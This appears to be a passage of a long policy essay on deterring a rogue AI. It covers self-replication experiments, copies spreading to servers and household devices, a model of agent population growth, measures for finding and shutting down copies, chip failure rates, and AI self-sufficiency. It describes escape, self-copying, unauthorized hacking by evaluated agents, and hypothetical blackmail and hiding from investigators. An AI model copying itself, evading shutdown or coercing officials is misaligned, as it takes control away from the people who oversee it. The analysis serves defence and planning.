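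Later tests covered the whole process of self-replication. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) claimed to be the first to show this, but their agent already had access to the machine it copied itself to. Air and colleagues required their agents to break into a test server first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, left a working copy of a model on the server in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81 percent. Both copied another company's openly available model because they had no access to their own weights.

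A smaller open model, which needs only one chip, copied itself in 33 percent of runs. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

The servers in these tests had a single deliberate weakness and none of the usual defenses, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable servers with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in the real world. Palisade also published a simulation in which one model made 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The simulation assumed an unlimited supply of targets, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers call the result an upper limit.

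A model's size is another obstacle to copying it. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, said that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine where people work with AI. Copying the trillion-parameter model would mean sending ten times as much data as in O'Reilly's example, and the copy would need eight large chips at the other end.

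### Copies on household devices

An AI could use a smaller model so that it doesn't need to find powerful servers. In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. The researchers expect the number of copies to double within days. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach the level needed to copy themselves this way by the end of 2026.

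The experiments behind this forecast were limited. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, copied software to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. The simulated devices required no login, and GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux software project, objected that the tests showed no self-replication at all. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers.

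Household devices are also very slow. The researchers split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly 25,000 words a day. A thousand such groups would produce a thousand times as much text but would not speed up a long task in which each step depends on the one before. At the same ratio of parameters to boxes, one copy of the trillion-parameter model would need about 580 boxes and would probably run even more slowly, because the boxes would spend more time exchanging data.

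An AI could leave a smaller model behind to act for it, but that model would be less capable and might not share its goals. How much of the AI survived would then depend on whether it considered the smaller model a continuation of itself.

### How many copies it takes to keep spreading

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating worked together to attack, without authorization, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This kind of cooperation is central to *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical model of whether a population of AI agents dies out or grows. The model counts only running systems, so copying an agent's weights increases the population only if it produces another working agent.

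In each round, the agents make a joint attempt to gain access to more machines. The expected change in their number, N, is:

change in N = N × (κ × p(N) - μ)

Here p(N) is the chance that the attempt succeeds with N agents, κ is the number of new agents that each existing one adds after a success, and μ is the fraction lost in each round, for example because people shut them down. The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If the agents don't cooperate, the chance of success doesn't depend on N. If they do, it rises with N, and the agents die out below a critical population and spread above it.

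In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents have a 10 percent chance of success but need a 20 percent chance for their population to grow. The critical population is then about 463. The other rows of the table apply their formula to conditions that people might create by shutting down agents faster or destroying machines that the agents could take over.

| Conditions | Chance of success needed | Critical population |
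|---|---|---|
| The original example | 20% | 463 |
| People shut down agents a quarter faster | 25% | about 2,900 |
| Each success yields half as many new agents | 40% | about 1.7 million |

If this is right, people would not have to find every copy. They could destroy enough machines to bring the number of agents below the critical population, then keep shutting down agents until none were left. The model's numbers can't be relied on for a real case, though. Crawley and Tanaka did not fit the model to any existing system, and they assume that doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only about 2 percent, which makes the critical population very sensitive to small changes. The critical population also falls as each agent becomes more capable. The model also leaves out the possibility that an AI stops spreading and stays stored on a few drives, with no running agents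 to shut down.

### Finding and shutting down copies

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the nonprofit MIRI consider how governments might shut down a rogue AI in an emergency. If the AI runs only in data centers, they think shutting it down would be fairly simple technically. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure anyone could shut it down, and say tracing the copies might be "effectively impossible". They suggest further study of drastic remedies: shutting down parts of the power grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and powerful cyberweapons.

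Their other proposals would make it harder for an AI to scatter copies in the first place. Cloud companies, banks and online job markets could check that their customers are real people. Governments could keep track of where AI chips are, and companies could build models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen file would be useless elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each measure is:

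| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centers | High |
| Securing model weights against theft | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

The measures that are ready cover large data centers and the chips shipped to them. Measures that would reach an AI on consumer machines would be intrusive, and most are not ready. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave home computers alone unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little compute.

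An AI could also copy itself before anyone detected it. In Palisade's tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Investigators would have more time if the copies ran on household devices and their number doubled every three days, but one group of devices could still grow to about a thousand groups in a month if nobody interfered.

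### Whether scattered copies make the threat empty

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. If he is right, people can't credibly threaten to eliminate an AI by destroying data centers. But threatening to destroy most of its computing capacity could still deter it, as long as people can find that capacity.

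The AI in the earlier example has 10,000 running copies. With E = 60, it would need a surviving share of 0.6, or 6,000 copies, to be safe from any threat. Those copies would need 6,000 servers that people could not find or reach, containing 48,000 of the most sought-after chips in the world. Running them on TV boxes instead would take about 3.5 million boxes, and each copy would write fewer than 34,000 tokens a day. An AI that moved its work to hidden devices would therefore immediately give up much of its power to protect itself against a threat that people might never carry out. On present evidence, scattered copies would be too slow to keep an AI that has partly taken over in power.

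A small number of copies on good chips is a more serious problem. The AI would give its remaining copies the most valuable work, such as blackmailing officials or hiding from investigators, so 1 percent of its capacity might preserve much more than 1 percent of what it valued. If value rose only with the square root of capacity, a tenth of the value would survive, and the threshold for the AI with E = 60 would rise only from 40 to 44 percent. But some kinds of power need a minimum number of copies. If the AI needed 1,000 copies to keep running the software of many firms, it would lose that power when it was reduced to 100.

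The threat is weakest against a patient AI that thinks it can rebuild. If the AI cares only about its size in the long run and sees a 60 percent chance of regaining everything, it is as hard to deter as one that would keep 60 percent of its machines. Crawley and Tanaka's model suggests that people could lower that chance by shutting down copies quickly and leaving few machines for the rest to take over. They would have to continue as long as any stored copy might remain, and an AI that expected them to give up after a few years could accept the destruction and wait.

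## How long an AI could run without human industry

Copies of an AI that survived an attack would still need working computers, and for now those depend on people to run power stations, replace failed parts and make new chips. If all of that work stopped, the AI would lose some of its capacity within days, but the chips already installed might last for years.

The table lists what a large AI system needs from people today. The times are rough estimates of how soon the AI would be affected if people stopped supplying only that item.

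| Need | What people do | When the AI would lose capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Staff power stations and control rooms, deliver fuel | Hours to days, depending on its generators |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, chillers and water supplies | Minutes if cooling stops, months if it slowly deteriorates |
| Repairs | Find and replace failed parts | Days for a large training run, months for running copies |
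| Spare parts | Make and ship cables, fans, memory and power supplies | Months |
| Grid equipment | Build and install transformers | Months to years, as old units fail |
| New chips | Run fabs and the mines, chemical plants and machine makers that supply them | Years |

Without repair crews, an AI might lose the ability to train a successor long before it lost the ability to act. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of machines, so one failure can halt them all. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time between failures at 15 to 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Running copies of an existing AI is less vulnerable to failures, because a failed server usually stops only one copy.

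### How fast chips fail

If a fraction f of an AI's chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, a fraction (1 - f)^t remains after t years. Manufacturers rarely publish failure rates, so most estimates of f come from a single case, Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78 percent to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty chips caused 148 interruptions and faults in the chips' memory caused 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

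If each of those 220 events had destroyed a chip, 1.3 percent of the chips would have died in 54 days, or about 9 percent in a year. The market research firm TrendForce also reports 9 percent. At that rate, 62 percent of the chips would remain after five years, and half after a little over seven.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a higher rate of one failure per chip every 50,000 hours of running, or about 17 percent a year. That rate counts all 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, including software and network faults, so it overstates how many chips break. A later Meta run on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Counting only hardware faults, and with eight chips to a server, that comes to about 8 percent per chip per year, compared with 13 to 14 percent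 for the Llama 3 run.

Many of these faults do not destroy hardware. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand Nvidia chips for a year after testing them and discarding the bad ones. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 faults, and only one AI chip (0.8 percent) needed replacing. The sample is small, though, and the chips were an older and much slower type than a powerful AI would use.

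At the other extreme, Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a claim by an unnamed Google architect that heavily used chips last one to three years. The blogger Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous employee. Cloud companies write chips off over six years, and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* forecasts that this will shorten only to five. The second-hand chips are also evidence against the claim, because data centers typically retire them after about three years. The table represents the architect's estimate as a 40 percent failure rate.

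| Chips failing each year | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 17% | 57% | 39% | 16% | 3.7 years |
| 40% | 22% | 8% | 1% | 1.4 years |

The 69-year figure is not credible because its formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, and no data center has run long enough to show that.

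### What happens without maintenance

All of these rates come from places where people kept the cooling running and replaced broken parts. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a study of 18,688 chips over six years, found that their reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed heat. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from a supercomputer to estimate that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity, even with repair crews.

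Failures of other parts can also put AI chips out of use. A server has more than 100 replaceable units, and Wen and colleagues treat a machine as out of action when one of them breaks. In a year, Cao and colleagues had to replace five ordinary processors, two network cards and one AI chip in a cluster of 16 servers with eight AI chips each. If each processor failure had permanently disabled a different server, the cluster would have lost the use of 31 percent of its AI chips.

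Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million chips would need only 480 spare servers if crews could replace failed ones within a day. It assumes 20 server failures an hour, so without crews the spares would run out in 24 hours. If every failure were permanent, half of the cluster's 125,000 servers would be gone in about six months. If resets fixed the same share of faults as in the second-hand cluster, losing half would take about three and a half years, which is probably a better estimate for an AI without technicians. Someone able to move parts from one broken server to another could keep the cluster running longer.

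Designers can also build data centers to run unattended. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands. After raising it two years later, the company reported that the servers had failed at one eighth the rate of servers on land. The submerged servers had no AI chips and drew power from the shore.

### Why losing the fabs would mostly stop growth

An AI with a steady supply of electricity and some repair crews could keep much of its computing capacity for years after the last chip plant closed, so the threat to destroy chip plants would matter mainly to an AI that wanted to grow.

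Suppose an AI looks ten years ahead and values each year's chips equally. If going further would only let it keep its present number of chips, and without the fabs that number would shrink by 9 percent a year, losing them would still leave it with 68 percent of what it valued. By the earlier formula, no threat to the fabs could then deter the AI with E = 60. If the AI instead expected its chips to double every two years, losing the fabs would leave it with only 9 percent of what it valued, and a 44 percent chance of losing them would be enough to deter it. These figures leave out any harm to the data centers.

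Such an AI could also buy old chips. Cao and colleagues say that millions reach the second-hand market with each new generation, and they priced their cluster of 128 old chips at 22,000 dollars in March 2026. Old chips are a poor substitute for new ones when running a large model. On one test with a model of 70 billion parameters, the 128 chips produced about 1,500 tokens a second, while eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips produced 37,000. The old chips also caused about 40 times the carbon emissions per token, mostly because they use much more electricity. An AI running on old chips would therefore need more power, which people might also cut off.

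### Where the machines and fabs are

In 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Google alone held roughly a quarter of the world total. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI sites.

Chip production is even more concentrated, since it relies on TSMC's plants in Taiwan and ASML's machines from the Netherlands. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

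Building new data centers can spread these machines fairly quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Chip plants take longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

If an AI's machines were distributed like the world's, the United States could destroy three quarters of them without another country's help. With a quarter of its machines left, the AI with E = 60 would hold back if it thought the chance of destruction was above 53 percent. If construction elsewhere cut the American share to half, that threshold would rise to 80 percent. The United States would also suffer most of the immediate losses from the destruction.

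### What already runs without people

Software now does part of the repair work. Google's HardwareDx uses a broken machine's test results to predict which part is faulty. Wen and colleagues report that Google had used it for six months across more than 50 clusters, and that it cut downtime by 18 percent on machines with Nvidia-type chips. Technicians still replace the parts, and experts take over when repeated attempts fail. The system reduces the skill needed for repairs more than the number of people needed, which might make it easier for an AI to use untrained helpers.

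Robots that could replace the technicians are less advanced. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee agree that factories already make humanoid robots, thousands or tens of thousands of them by Cotra's account, and that these robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thinks the robots' software limits them more than their bodies do. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, points to the difficulty of matching the human hand, with its many touch sensors, and to the cost of repairing robots that wear out quickly. He also thinks that chip plants have probably automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining workers are there to fix machines when something unexpected happens.

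A few data centers already operate underground, such as the one in the former Lefdal mine in Norway. Most of the promised hardening of sites in the Gulf has not been done yet. Burying a data center would protect it from attack but would not make its chips last longer, and it would still need a way to get rid of heat and usually an outside power line.

Companies have launched far less computing hardware into orbit than they plan to. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google announced the same month that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. A satellite has its own solar power, and most governments would be unable to reach it. But satellites are so hard to repair that the AI would have to accept failures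 or launch replacements, which would require chip plants and rocket factories on the ground.

Yamakawa (2024) suggests that running AI systems in space could help them acquire the technologies they need to sustain themselves faster. The suggestion comes from an analysis done with Google's Gemini model, so it is weak evidence about engineering.

### How long AI will need people

In an essay from early 2026, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations and buildings, and eventually mine quartz, make silicon wafers and print chips on them. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees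 a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly machines spread once they work. Lee points to a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready for wide use six years earlier but are still not everywhere. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can, because chips are scarce and making more would be very profitable. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

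Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on much of that knowledge by then, and that capable AIs could work out the rest by experiment. She adds that AI might also bypass today's factories by designing small self-replicating machines based on biology. Neither can easily estimate when that might happen.

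80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* falls between the two, suggesting that feedback loops other than AI improving its own software might take 5 to 20 years.

An AI that had partly taken over would not need to be completely self-sufficient, since some people would work for it. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and says that once it needed only thousands, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could sustain it. Lee thinks that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would still need far more than thousands. Mines, cables and crawl spaces are spread around the world, and someone has to be at each of them to do the small part of the job that a robot cannot.

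Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Cotra edits, divides the automation of any industry into three stages. Machines reach "adequacy" when they could produce something, however slowly, if all the people stopped working. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Cotra expects AI research to pass through all three stages within several years, and the industries that make and power chips to follow. For an AI that cared mainly about survival, a threat to withdraw or destroy human industry would lose most of its deterrent effect at adequacy, long before people stopped being useful.

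### How long the threat would have force

Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own machines would also destroy itself. She concludes that an AI attempting a takeover would first take steps toward self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for those steps. Bengio and colleagues argue that self-preservation would probably emerge whatever an AI's original goal. That would also give an AI a reason to become self-sufficient. An AI that depends on people is exposed to their mistakes and wars as well as their threats, so it would have some reason to end that dependence even if nobody had threatened it.

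People would probably not know when the AI had stopped depending on human industry. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the physical work and nobody knows whether the AI could manage without the remaining people. That uncertainty would make people more likely to rely on an empty threat or to strike too early.

The threat could fail well before the AI becomes self-sufficient. Suppose the surviving share of the AI with E = 60 is a tenth today and grows by a fixed number of percentage points a year as the AI gains its own robots, spare parts and sites. The table shows how long the threat would deter it.

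| AI's estimate of the chance that people carry out the threat | Share grows 5 points a year | Share grows 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 60% | 4.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 100% | 10 years | 5 years |

Announcing the threat might shorten this time by giving the AI a reason to hurry, much as the strikes in the Gulf led companies there to spread out their sites. Suppose that before the announcement the AI puts the chance of destruction at 50 percent and its share grows by 5 points a year, and that the announcement doubles this rate. If the AI's estimate stays at 50 percent, the threat lasts one year instead of two. If the estimate rises to 60 percent, the threat lasts only a few months longer than the original two years. If people convince the AI that destruction is certain, the threat lasts five years. A vague or unconvincing threat could therefore be worse than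 announcing nothing, while thorough preparation could more than make up for the AI's haste.

People could also slow an AI's progress toward self-sufficiency. Cotra notes that self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability, since an AI able to run power stations through robots would still rely on people if they kept doing the work. Governments could require human crews at power stations and limit how many robots a fab may use. Companies would lose money by complying, and a country that refused to adopt such rules would attract the AI's investment.

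An agreement could, among other things, forbid the AI from building robot factories. Factories take years to build and are much harder to hide than copies of a file, so people would have a fair chance of noticing a violation. But one more automated factory, like other small steps, would not justify a blackout, so the AI could keep building them until the threat no longer deterred it.
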